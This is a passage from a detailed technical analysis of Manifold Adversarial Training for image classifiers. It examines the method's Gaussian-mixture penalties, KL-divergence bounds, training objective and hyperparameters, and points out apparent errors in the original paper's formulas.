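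The covariance update averages $zz^\top$ instead of $(z-\mu_j)(z-\mu_j)^\top$, so it measures spread around the origin rather than the class mean. For a class with one feature, mean 2 and variance 1, the estimate would settle at 1 + 2² = 5. This may be only an error in the pseudocode, but if the code follows the printed formula, each Gaussian is too wide in the direction of its mean.

### The information regulariser

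A single Gaussian describes a class well only if its features form a compact cluster, and ordinary training does not ensure this. In *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on MNIST with only two features in its last hidden layer so they could plot them. The softmax loss separated the ten digits, but the features of each digit remained widely scattered.

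MAT therefore adds a term that pulls the features of each class together. Zhang and colleagues derive it from the mutual information between a feature vector and a class, which measures how much more probable the class becomes once z is known:

$$I(j,z)=\log\frac{P(z\mid j)}{P(z)}=\log\frac{P(j\mid z)}{P(j)}=\log P(j\mid z)+\log C$$

The last step uses P(j) = 1/C. Since log C is constant, maximising the mutual information is the same as maximising the log probability of the correct class given z. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but their formula multiplies log P(j|z) by the number of classes instead of adding the logarithm of that number. Used as written, the formula would make the gradient ten times too large for ten classes. The error probably doesn't affect the method, because they use only part of the expression.

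By Bayes' rule, the log probability has two terms:

$$\log P(j\mid z)=\log\mathcal N(z;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)-\log\sum_{k=1}^{C}\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Zhang and colleagues treat the second term as a normaliser and drop it. This leaves the information regulariser, which is the log density of each labelled feature vector under the Gaussian of its class. Training maximises it alongside the other parts of the objective.

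But the normaliser depends on z, and it is the only term that involves the other classes. Suppose there are two classes and one feature, both variances are 1, and every feature lies exactly on its class mean. With means of +2 and −2, the log density is −0.92 and the log probability of the correct class is −0.0003. If both means move to 0, the log density is still −0.92, but the log probability falls to −0.69, which is chance level. The regulariser therefore rewards compact classes but not separated ones, so the ordinary classification loss has to keep the classes apart.

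### Center loss

If every covariance is the identity matrix, the regulariser reduces to a simple squared distance:

$$-\log\mathcal N(z;\mu_y,I)=\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|_2^2+\tfrac D2\log 2\pi$$

Apart from the constant, this is the center loss of Wen and colleagues, which they add to the softmax loss with a small weight. They developed it for face recognition, where a network has to compare people who were not in its training data. The network compares them by the distance between their feature vectors, so scattered features reduce its accuracy. Adding center loss raised accuracy from 97.37% to 99.28% on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person.

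Wen and colleagues also warn that a network trained on center loss alone would shrink all its features and centres to zero. MAT's regulariser has the same weakness, since it too has no term that separates the classes.

With a general covariance, the term can pull features toward their class mean more strongly when the class is compact. The gradient of center loss is $z-\mu$, so if a class contracts to half its spread, the typical gradient also halves. With a general covariance, the gradient is $\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$. If the covariance measures spread around the class mean, the same contraction halves the distance but quadruples the inverse covariance, so the typical gradient doubles.

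Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, keep both terms of the log probability. They replace the softmax layer with P(j|z), computed from the class Gaussians, and train it with cross-entropy loss. They also add the log density of each feature under its own class's Gaussian, with a small weight, usually 0.1. This second term makes the classes compact. The classification loss alone does not, because a feature can lie far from its own class mean and still be correctly classified if it is even further from the other means.

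They also object to combining center loss with a softmax layer, because the two measure similarity differently. The softmax layer scores a feature vector by its inner product with each class's weights, while center loss uses Euclidean distance. MAT also combines the two.

The objection is reasonable, but their own MNIST results suggest that the mismatch reduces accuracy only slightly. With 100 features, the softmax loss alone gave an error of 0.68%, and adding center loss reduced it to 0.47%. Their consistent Gaussian version had an error of 0.49%. It outperformed center loss, with an error of 0.39%, only after they added a margin, which requires each feature to be closer to its own class mean than to any other class mean by an amount that grows with its distance from its own.

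In the same paper, Wan and colleagues also expect the features of a network trained with softmax and center loss to deviate from a Gaussian mixture, which would make the estimated densities inaccurate. This warning matters more for MAT, whose Gaussians may therefore describe its features only roughly.

Fitting a density to features that are themselves being trained can also fail. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, considered maximising the log density of each feature under the whole mixture. They found that this had trivial solutions in which the features either collapse to the origin or grow without limit, depending on the weight of the term. They instead maximise a lower bound, which amounts to penalising the average squared distance from each feature to all the class means.

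### KL divergence between two Gaussians

For single Gaussians, the KL divergence has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_1,\Sigma_1)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu_2,\Sigma_2)\big)=\tfrac12\Big[\log\frac{|\Sigma_2|}{|\Sigma_1|}+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2^{-1}\Sigma_1)+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top\Sigma_2^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)-D\Big]$$

The first two terms compare the shapes of the Gaussians, and the third measures the distance between their centres. The −D makes the result zero when the Gaussians are equal, because the trace is then D.

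If the covariances are equal, only the distance term remains:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between their centres, which measures distance relative to the spread in each direction. In one dimension, it is half the square of the number of standard deviations between the centres. For example, two Gaussians with variance 1 and centres 0.5 apart have a KL divergence of 0.125.

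### KL divergence between two mixtures

The KL divergence between two Gaussian mixtures f and g has no closed-form formula. The divergence is the average of log f − log g over points drawn from f. If g were a single Gaussian, log g would be a quadratic function of the point, and its average would depend only on the mean and covariance of f. But because g is a mixture, log g is the logarithm of a sum, which does not split into simple terms.

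*Guaranteed bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of univariate mixtures* (2016) cites a proof that the KL divergence between mixtures is not analytic, even in one dimension. According to *Consistency issues in Gaussian Mixture Models reduction algorithms* (2021), its gradient with respect to the mixture's parameters has no closed form either. This is inconvenient for a method like MAT, which must differentiate its penalty both to find the perturbation and to update the weights.

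The usual reference method is Monte Carlo estimation, which draws many points from f and averages log(f/g) over them. It converges to the right answer but takes a lot of computation, so MAT uses a faster approximation from Goldberger, Gordon and Greenspan (2003), *An Efficient Image Similarity Measure based on Approximations of KL-Divergence*. To search a collection for images with similar colours and layout, they fitted a mixture of four to eight Gaussians to each image's pixels and compared two images by comparing their mixtures.

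Suppose f has components $f_i$ with weights $a_i$, and g has components $g_j$ with weights $b_j$. Their approximation matches each component of f to the most similar component of g, allowing for the weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{match}}(f\,\|\,g)=\sum_i a_i\min_j\Big[\mathrm{KL}(f_i\,\|\,g_j)+\log\frac{a_i}{b_j}\Big]$$

Every term now compares two single Gaussians, so the exact formula applies. The approximation assumes that, around each component of f, one component of g accounts for nearly all of g's density. This holds if the components are far apart and fails if they overlap.

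Goldberger and colleagues measured the effect on random five-dimensional mixtures, widening the Gaussians by a scale factor to increase their overlap. They compared matching with a Monte Carlo estimate from 100 points and with the unscented transform, which averages log g over ten carefully chosen points around each component of f. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true divergence.

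| Scale factor | Matching | Monte Carlo, 100 points | Unscented transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 18% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 8.9% | 6.7% |

Matching is much less accurate, but it took about a seventh as long as the unscented transform. It did better at ranking mixtures than at measuring divergences. When picking the most similar of four mixtures, it agreed with a 10,000-point Monte Carlo estimate in 99% of trials at the smallest overlap and 73% at the largest.

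Hershey and Olsen proposed a softer version of matching in 2007, the variational approximation. Durrieu, Thiran and Kelly (2012), in *Lower and Upper Bounds for Approximation of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give it as

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{var}}(f\,\|\,g)=\sum_i a_i\log\frac{\sum_k a_k\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(f_i\|f_k)}}{\sum_j b_j\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(f_i\|g_j)}}$$

This approximation includes every component of g, giving nearby ones the most weight, instead of choosing one match. The numerator corrects for overlap among the components of f. Durrieu and colleagues compared it with Monte Carlo estimates from a million points, using synthetic mixtures with up to ten components in 1, 3 and 39 dimensions. It tended to overestimate large divergences, but for small ones it did about as well as the other approximations they tested.

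They also derived strict upper and lower bounds, but these were loose. For a 39-dimensional Gaussian compared with itself, the upper bound is about 6.0, while the true divergence is zero. The average of the two bounds, however, was a good estimate. Researchers still use these approximations for learned features, as in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025).

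### The bound that MAT uses

MAT simplifies matching further by pairing the components in order, so that the Gaussian for class j in one mixture always goes with the Gaussian for class j in the other. All the weights are 1/C, so the terms involving weights vanish, and the result is an upper bound on the true divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,g)\le\frac1C\sum_{j=1}^{C}\mathrm{KL}(f_j\,\|\,g_j)$$

Goldberger and colleagues derive this kind of bound by supposing that each point has a tag naming the component that produced it. The tags give extra information for telling the two mixtures apart, so the divergence between the tagged distributions is at least as large as the divergence between the untagged mixtures. The bound is zero when the two mixtures are identical, as is sensible for a measure of change.

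Zhang and colleagues omit the factor 1/C from the right-hand side. The inequality still holds, but with ten classes the bound is ten times larger than necessary. The omission also changes the balance between the latent and label penalties, because MAT adds them directly, without the tuned weight that would usually compensate for a constant factor.

### The same mixture for every image

Applying this bound to MAT has a more serious problem. Goldberger and colleagues fit a separate mixture to each image, so they can compare two images by comparing their mixtures. MAT has a single mixture u for the whole training set, and perturbing one image does not change it. The KL divergence between u and itself is zero, and so is every term of the bound.

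Zhang and colleagues write the latent penalty as the divergence between $P_{GM}(h(x))$ and $P_{GM}(h(x+r))$, and describe $P_{GM}$ as the Gaussian mixture representation of the latent features. But a KL divergence compares two distributions, and evaluating the mixture at z gives only a single number, u(z). The abstract of the journal version, *Manifold adversarial training for supervised and semi-supervised learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021), defines smoothness by the largest variation of the mixture, which also doesn't specify which distributions are compared.

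Zhang and colleagues define the penalty for each input x. A second mixture fitted to the perturbed features of a whole batch would instead give a penalty for the batch, so the distribution $P_z$ has to depend on z in some other way, which they do not specify. The two readings below are reconstructed from the surrounding formulas and text.

### The membership reading

The first possibility is that $P_z$ is the list of probabilities that z belongs to each class:

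$$q_j(z)=\frac{\mathcal N(z;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}{\sum_k\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)},\qquad M=\sum_{j=1}^{C}q_j(z)\log\frac{q_j(z)}{q_j(z')}$$

where z′ = h(x + r). One sentence in the MAT paper supports this, since Zhang and colleagues describe each component of the mixture as the probability that a feature vector belongs to the corresponding class.

However, these probabilities are themselves the output distribution of a second classifier that uses the same features. Wan and colleagues trained this classifier in place of a softmax layer in 2018. If all classes have the same covariance Σ, it has the same form as the softmax layer, with weights $w_j=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_j$ and constants $b_j=-\tfrac12\mu_j^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_j$. The only difference is that the weights come from the class means and covariance instead of gradient descent.

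On this reading, M is another label penalty. It can still differ from L, because the two classifiers can disagree. But M reduces the features to C probabilities before comparing them, which hardly fits the argument that MAT works in a more informative space than the labels.

Some of the information that cancels out of the membership probabilities could be useful. In the example with means +2 and −2 and variance 1, features at z = 2 and z = 20 both belong to the positive class with near certainty, but the second is 18 standard deviations from the class mean and its log density is lower by 162. Wan and colleagues suggest using this kind of difference to reject adversarial images, and report that several of these images had extremely low densities.

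### The distance reading

The second possibility is that $P_z$ is a mixture whose components all have their centre at z and take their shapes from the class covariances:

$$P_z=\frac1C\sum_{j=1}^{C}\mathcal N(z,\Sigma_j)$$

Perturbing the image then moves every component from z to z′ without changing its shape. Since the two Gaussians in each pair have the same covariance, the exact formula reduces to half the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the bound becomes

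$$M=\frac1{2C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}(z-z')^\top\Sigma_j^{-1}(z-z')$$

This reading gives the bound a purpose and fits the stated aim of keeping the latent representations of the clean and perturbed images close together. If all the covariances are equal, the components coincide, each mixture is a single Gaussian, and the bound is exact. If the covariances differ, the components still overlap heavily because they share a centre, so the bound may be far above the true divergence. This matters little for training, because the bound is itself a reasonable measure of how far the representations move.

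Dividing by the covariance makes the penalty more useful than a plain squared distance, which a network can reduce without becoming smoother. For example, the network could halve all its features and double the weights of its last layer, which would cut the squared distance between z and z′ to a quarter without changing any prediction. The covariances would also fall to a quarter once the running averages caught up, so the Mahalanobis distance would not change.

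Under this reading, the class means drop out of the formula because $P_z$ is centred on z, wherever the classes lie. This fits poorly with the mixture that Zhang and colleagues introduce, which has one mean for each class.

### A one-dimensional example

Take two classes with means +2 and −2 and variance 1, and suppose that a perturbation moves a feature from z = 2 to z′ = 1.5. On the membership reading, the log odds of the positive class are 4z, so they fall from 8 to 6, and the probability falls from 0.99966 to 0.99753. The penalty is

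$$0.99966\log\frac{0.99966}{0.99753}+0.00034\log\frac{0.00034}{0.00247}\approx0.0015$$

Under the distance reading, each component contributes ½(0.5)² = 0.125, about 85 times as much. Averaging over the two components also gives 0.125, and summing them without the factor 1/C gives 0.25.

The order reverses for a movement of the same length across the boundary between the classes:

| Movement of the feature | Membership reading | Distance reading, per component |
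|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1.5 | 0.0015 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 to −0.25 | 0.46 | 0.125 |

The membership penalty is large only where moving the feature changes its likely class, while the distance penalty depends only on how far the feature moves relative to the spread of the classes.

The oddity in the covariance update could change these numbers considerably. If both variances settle at 5 instead of 1, moving from 2 to 1.5 gives 0.012 on the membership reading and 0.025 on the distance reading, so the two differ by a factor of two instead of 85.

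The distance reading seems more likely. A KL divergence between lists of class probabilities is a short sum that needs no approximation, so under the membership reading Zhang and colleagues would have had no reason to use a bound for Gaussian mixtures. If the distance reading is right, the class means affect training only through the information regulariser, while the covariances also affect it through the latent penalty.

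## The combined objective and its training algorithm

Zhang and colleagues first released MAT as a preprint in July 2018, when they had tested the method only on clean images. They rewrote the preprint substantially in 2019, adding experiments with attacks and stating the training objective as a max–min problem. The final version appeared in the journal *Neural Networks*, online in March 2021 and in print that August.

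The MAT paper argues that features hold more information than label probabilities, and suggests that adversarial methods that use only the output may generalise less well as a result. It compares MAT with older manifold methods, which map data to a few dimensions while keeping neighbouring points close together. In MAT, the neighbours are an image and its perturbed copy. The "manifold" in the name is the set of Gaussian mixtures that represent the features, not the surface on which natural images are sometimes supposed to lie. KL divergence measures the separation between these mixtures.

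The output can't contain more information than the features, since the network computes it from them. But it can contain just as much, and this happens in MAT's own MNIST experiments. The network there, LeNet++, has only two features in its last hidden layer. For any two labels k and j,

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_j}=(w_k-w_j)^\top z+b_k-b_j$$

Two such equations are normally enough to solve for both features, and ten labels supply nine independent ones, so the ten probabilities determine z exactly. M therefore uses no more information than L on MNIST, and if it helps there, it must be because it weighs changes differently. On CIFAR-10, M may use information that L lacks, because the network has 128 features before the output layer and nine equations cannot determine them.

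### The objective

MAT adds the two penalties without a weight between them:

$$S(x,r)=L(x,r)+M(x,r)$$

The full problem, in the 2019 version, is

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\log p(y\mid x)\;-\;\frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}}\log S(x,r)\;+\;\lambda_2 I$$

Each image has its own r. The first term is the ordinary classification objective, the second makes the network smooth, and I is the information regulariser, the log density of each labelled feature vector under the Gaussian of its class. (The MAT papers write N for both the labelled and the total count.)

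Only the first and third terms need labels, so the second can use every image, as in VAT. Labels still affect the second term indirectly, because the covariances inside M come only from labelled features. This could distort the penalty when there are few labels. The network sees the same labelled images repeatedly, and the regulariser pulls their features towards the class means, so those features probably end up more tightly packed than the unlabelled ones. If M is a Mahalanobis distance, as is likely for the reasons in the previous section, the small covariances then exaggerate how far the unlabelled features move.

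The weight on the regulariser is also ambiguous. The 2019 formula for I is a sum over images, while the other two terms are averages. With 32 labelled images in a batch and $\lambda_2=0.1$, a sum would give each image's log density 3.2 times the weight of its classification term, while an average would give it 0.1 times that weight. The average seems more likely despite the printed formula, since Wan and colleagues also used a weight of about 0.1 for a similar term.

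### One training step

With one power iteration, which is what Zhang and colleagues recommend, an update runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones. In the semi-supervised experiments these contain 32 images each on CIFAR-10, and 32 and 128 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.
2. Compute the features and the output distribution for each clean image, and draw a random unit vector d for each.
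3. Compute the features at x + ξd, where ξ is tiny, and the penalty M between them and the clean features. Backpropagate M to the pixels and rescale the gradient to unit length. This is the new d.
4. Set r = εd.
5. Compute the features and the output distribution at x + r, and from these both M and L.
6. Combine log S with the classification term and the information regulariser, and update the weights. The class means and covariances stay fixed during this step.
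7. Group the labelled features by class, and move the stored means and covariances slightly towards the values for the batch.

Step 3 starts slightly away from x because the gradient of M at x is zero, like that of L in VAT.

Step 4 of the algorithm box gives r = ξd, but the equations give r = εd. This is presumably a slip, like the missing ε in VAT's own algorithm box. With r = ξd, the radius ε would have no effect, yet Zhang and colleagues tuned it.

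The covariance update in step 7, as printed in both preprints, doesn't subtract the mean. This changes M and also weakens the information regulariser. In the earlier example, the stored variance settles at 5 instead of 1, so the pull towards the class mean is a fifth as strong as it should be.

Neither preprint gives values for the averaging constants γ and γ′, so anyone reimplementing MAT has to choose them without guidance. On CIFAR-10, a batch of 32 labelled images has about three per class, and three feature vectors can span at most three of the 128 dimensions. A covariance estimate therefore needs around 40 batches to cover them all. If γ′ were 0.9, the running average would mostly reflect the last ten or so batches, and its inverse would be very large in the directions those batches missed. M would then mainly penalise movement in those directions. A value much closer to 1, or a diagonal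 covariance, would reduce the problem.

### Cost

Zhang and colleagues count two forward and two backward passes per update. The first pair finds r, and the second updates the weights. Miyato and colleagues count three backward passes for VAT. The counts differ mostly because Miyato and colleagues count the classification loss and the smoothness penalty separately, while Zhang and colleagues count them together. Both methods evaluate the network at x, x + ξd and x + r.

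MAT adds the Gaussians to VAT. Inverting their covariances takes little time at this scale, although Zhang and colleagues worry that it may be slow. Inverting a 128 × 128 matrix takes on the order of two million operations, or about 20 million for ten classes. A forward pass for one image takes roughly 750 million multiplications, based on the layer sizes that Miyato and colleagues list for the CIFAR-10 network. An MAT update should therefore take about as long as a VAT update. Any reason to keep only the diagonal of each covariance would be the noise in the estimates, not the computing time.

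### Settings and units

For supervised learning, Zhang and colleagues report these settings:

| Dataset | Radius ε | Smoothness weight λ₁ | Regulariser weight λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The paper reports choosing the hyperparameters by splitting the training set into 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation. That is possible for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, but not for CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000. Perhaps the CIFAR-10 validation set was 10,000 of these, as it was for Miyato and colleagues. If it was the 10,000 test images instead, the CIFAR-10 results would be too optimistic.

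The preprints do not state how the inputs were scaled, which makes the perturbation radius hard to interpret. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of length 20 changes each value by about 0.36 on average (20 divided by the square root of 3,072). If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is over a third of the full range and would wreck the image. If they run from 0 to 255, it is about a third of one brightness level, which is too small to see.

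MAT's perturbation length of 20 probably applies to whitened images. Zhang and colleagues took their CIFAR-10 network from VAT and say that their semi-supervised experiments follow VAT's setup. Miyato and colleagues preprocess CIFAR-10 with ZCA whitening, a linear transformation that removes the correlations between pixels and gives every direction the same variance across the dataset. If that variance is 1, a typical image has a length of about 55, so a perturbation of length 20 is 36% as long as the image. In *vat tf*, the TensorFlow code for VAT's semi-supervised experiments, the CIFAR-10 training command sets the radius to 10. If MAT uses the same preprocessing, its perturbations are twice as long as VAT's. VAT's best perturbations already came close to destroying the images.

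Whitening also changes which perturbations count as small. Natural images vary much more in their broad patterns of light and dark than in their fine texture, so a step of fixed length in whitened coordinates changes the pixels much more along a broad pattern than along fine texture. A radius of 20 for MAT therefore can't be converted into a single pixel distance.

On MNIST, MAT's radius of 2 matches the best radius for VAT. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a perturbation of this size changes each pixel by about 0.07 on average, which is plausible. This suggests but doesn't prove that both groups scaled pixels to that range.

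### What the logarithm does

VAT penalises L, but MAT penalises log S. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why they use the logarithm. It is probably not a misprint copied from the log-likelihood beside it, because it appears in the objective and the algorithm of both preprints, and again in a sentence of explanation in the second. However, when they plot smoothness during training, they average L and M without a logarithm.

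The logarithm doesn't affect which perturbation is worst, because log S is largest where S is largest. It does change the training of the weights considerably:

$$\nabla_\theta\log S=\frac{\nabla_\theta L+\nabla_\theta M}{L+M}$$

Dividing by S makes MAT's penalty behave like a plain penalty with weight $\lambda_1/S$, which differs for every image. With $\lambda_1=0.01$, an image with S = 1 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with S = 0.001 gets a weight of 10. MAT thus gives more weight to images around which the network is already smooth, whereas VAT concentrates on those around which it is rough. In MAT, halving S from 0.002 to 0.001 improves the objective as much as halving it from 2 to 1.

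It also changes what the radius does. When ε is small, S is approximately ε² times a quantity s that doesn't depend on ε, so

$$\log S\approx 2\log\varepsilon+\log s$$

The first term doesn't involve the network's weights, so it drops out of the gradient. Doubling a small radius makes the penalty four times as strong in VAT but has no effect in MAT, where only $\lambda_1$ controls the strength. The radius matters in MAT only when it is too large for the quadratic approximation to hold, as a radius of 20 on CIFAR-10 very probably is.

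Putting M inside the same logarithm as L also weakens the gradient of L. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, where a feature moves from 2 to 1.5, the distance reading gives M = 0.125. Suppose the softmax layer agrees with the class probabilities in that example, so that L = 0.0015. If L were alone inside the logarithm, its gradient would be multiplied by 1/0.0015, or about 670. With M added, the multiplier is 1/0.1265, or about 8. So where M is much larger than L, the smoothing from M largely replaces the smoothing from L instead of adding to it.

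Finally, log S has no lower limit, so the objective improves without bound as S approaches zero, for instance in a network that gives every image the same features and the same output. The information regulariser is also unbounded, because each time the spread of a class with one feature halves, its average log density rises by log 2 once the stored variance reflects the change. The objective therefore has no maximum. This may not matter much in practice, since training stops after a finite number of steps and the classification term opposes a complete collapse. But a careful implementation would probably add a small constant to S before taking the logarithm, which the printed algorithm does not do.

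### Which penalty chooses the perturbation

In the 2018 version, Zhang and colleagues define r as the perturbation that maximises M, and then compute L at the same r. They note that VAT would use a different perturbation. In the 2019 version, r must instead minimise the whole objective. Since only S depends on r, this means maximising L + M.

The algorithm did not change to match. In the 2019 version, the derivation of the search and the algorithm box both still use the Hessian of M alone. The abstract of the 2021 version also describes perturbations that disturb the latent space as much as possible. The experiments therefore most likely used M alone to find the perturbation. If so, L in MAT can't exceed the value VAT would find with an exact search of the same radius.

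Leaving L out of the search saves almost no computing time, because once the network has computed the features at x + ξd, it needs only one more small layer to get the label probabilities. The search could then follow the gradient of L + M. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues preferred M because the method was mainly about the latent space, but in that case the joint problem in the 2019 version doesn't describe what they did.

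### From MAT back to VAT

The table compares the two methods in the form in which their creators describe them.

| | VAT | MAT |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | L | log(L + M) |
| Search for r maximises | L | M |
| Term for compact classes | none | λ₂I |
| Clean prediction during the weight update | constant | not marked as constant |

MAT becomes VAT if we delete M from the penalty, set $\lambda_2$ to zero, replace log L with L, and search for r with L. The smoothness weight then becomes VAT's α. The last row shows a less important difference. Miyato and colleagues use a separate symbol for the current weights to show that the clean prediction stays fixed, whereas Zhang and colleagues write the same weights on both sides of each divergence, though their code may well have held the clean side fixed too.

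Only one of these changes, removing the information regulariser, can be made by choosing a hyperparameter. No values of $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and ε turn MAT into VAT, so VAT is not a special case of MAT. Center loss is a special case, because setting $\lambda_1$ to zero and every covariance to the identity reduces MAT to the softmax loss with center loss added.

If M were deleted and the logarithm kept, the method would behave quite differently from VAT on unlabelled images. In the two-class network used earlier to derive VAT's penalty, L is about ½ε²p(1−p)‖w‖². Suppose training moves the boundary away from an image, without changing the slope w, until the image's p rises from 0.99 to 0.999. L then falls by a factor of about ten. This barely reduces VAT's penalty, because L was already small, but it reduces log L by 2.3 whatever L's starting value. A logarithmic label penalty therefore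 keeps pushing the network towards confident predictions, much like the optional entropy term that Miyato and colleagues add to VAT. The effect is probably weaker in MAT itself, because S can't fall below M and, on the distance reading, M doesn't shrink just because the network becomes more confident.

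## Where feature smoothness and label smoothness differ

For a small perturbation r, both penalties are quadratic in r, so we can compare them by comparing their matrices. Zhang and colleagues use a quadratic approximation of M to search for r, but they don't write out its matrix or compare it with that of L, so the comparison below is a new derivation. It assumes the distance reading of M, half the average squared Mahalanobis distance that the features move, which is the more likely of the two readings.

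### The two penalties to second order

Let J hold the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, so that a small perturbation moves the features by about Jr. Let W hold the last layer's weights, with one row for each label, so that the label scores change by about WJr. (The earlier formula for VAT's Hessian used J for this whole product.) Then

$$M\approx\tfrac12\,r^\top J^\top\Sigma^{-1}J\,r$$

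$$L\approx\tfrac12\,r^\top J^\top W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W J\,r$$

Here $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the average of the classes' inverse covariances, and p is the vector of label probabilities at x.

Both formulas start from the movement of the features, Jr. M measures that movement relative to the spread within a class.

In L, W turns the movement into a change in each label score, v = WJr. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that the middle matrix gives the variance of these changes when a label is drawn at random with probabilities p. L is about half that variance. If every score rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the softmax probabilities do not change.

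For example, suppose three labels have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their scores change by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. The mean change is 0.06 and the variance is 0.0204, so L is about 0.0102. The exact KL divergence is 0.0099.

### The Fisher information metric

Research on adversarial robustness knows the matrix in L as the Fisher information matrix of the input:

$$F(x)=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x\log p_k\,(\nabla_x\log p_k)^\top$$

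The Fisher information matrix is the same matrix as the Hessian H in VAT. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) uses it to measure the distance between images. Two images with similar pixel values are far apart by this measure if the network gives them very different predictions.

The attack by Zhao and colleagues moves the image along the top eigenvector of F and reverses the step if it fails to raise the loss on the true label. VAT has no rule for choosing between the two directions.

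Defences also use F. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (2019) proposes keeping the top eigenvalue of F small, as VAT's penalty does at small radii. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the top eigenvector from a much smaller matrix, with one row and column per label. This replaces power iteration but needs a gradient for every label. They then train on the true label at the perturbed image, so they use F to choose the perturbation but not as the penalty.

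None of these papers considers M, but it fits the same framework. A Gaussian with centre z and fixed covariance Σ has Fisher information Σ⁻¹ about its centre, and J converts this into Fisher information about the pixels. M and L are therefore the same kind of quantity for different distributions.

Label smoothness (L) and feature smoothness (M) differ in how many directions they cover. On CIFAR-10, an image can move in 3,072 independent directions, and MAT's network has 128 features and ten labels. To second order, L responds to at most nine of those directions and M to at most 128, so M still ignores at least 2,944.

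### A two-dimensional example

In this example, a network maps an input (x₁, x₂) to features z = (3x₁, x₂), and the scores of its two labels differ by 2z₂. The first feature is three times as sensitive as the second, but it does not affect the predicted label. The perturbation has length ε = 0.1.

A step along x₁ moves the features by (0.3, 0). With identity covariance, M = ½(0.3)² = 0.045, and L is zero because the scores don't change. A step along x₂ moves the features by (0, 0.1), so M = ½(0.1)² = 0.005. The score difference changes by 0.2, so L ≈ ½p(1−p)(0.2)², where p is the probability of the first label.

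| Direction of the step | M, identity covariance | M, Σ = diag(9, 1) | L at p = 0.5 | L at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

VAT perturbs the input along x₂, the only direction that affects the prediction. With identity covariance, a search that maximizes M picks x₁ instead, where the label penalty is zero. MAT probably searches with M alone, so adding M can remove the label smoothing that MAT is supposed to inherit from VAT. Maximizing L + M doesn't help here, because the sum is 0.045 along x₁ and only 0.010 along x₂.

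The features would have covariance diag(9, 1) if x₁ and x₂ varied independently within each class, each with variance 1. With this covariance, M is 0.005 in every direction, so power iteration on M returns its random starting direction and MAT's perturbation is random. L averages half its maximum over these random directions. Searching with L + M would now pick x₂, clearly at p = 0.5 (0.010 against 0.005) but only narrowly at p = 0.99 (0.0052 against 0.0050).

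### A small M limits L, but not the reverse

The predictions depend on the image only through the features, so they can't change much if the features hardly move. For small perturbations, the two quadratic forms give

$$L\;\lesssim\;\lambda_p\,\big\|W\Sigma^{1/2}\big\|_2^2\;M$$

where $\lambda_p$ is the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ and ‖·‖₂ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that $\lambda_p$ never exceeds ½. The rest of the constant depends on the size of the last layer's weights, measured against the spread of the features.

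There is also a version without the approximation. If v is the actual change in the label scores, then L is exactly $\log\sum_i p_ie^{v_i}-\sum_i p_iv_i$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, limits this to an eighth of the squared gap between the largest and smallest entries of v. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$L\;\le\;\tfrac14\,\max_{j,k}\,(w_j-w_k)^\top\Sigma\,(w_j-w_k)\;M$$

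This bound holds at any radius. In the two-dimensional example with identity covariance, the constant is 1, so L can't exceed M, and at p = 0.5 a step along x₂ comes very close to the limit. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with class means of +2 and −2 and variance 1, the constant is 4. A feature that crossed the boundary from 0.25 to −0.25 had M = 0.125, so L could be at most 0.5, and its actual value was 0.46.

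Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a similar result for the ordinary training loss, using the plain distance that the features move. The average rise in the loss under attack is at most that distance multiplied by a measure of the size of W and a constant. They also show that the predicted label y can't change if the features move less than

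$$\min_{j\ne y}\frac{s_y-s_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of label j on the clean image. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in their tests some images that failed it were still robust.

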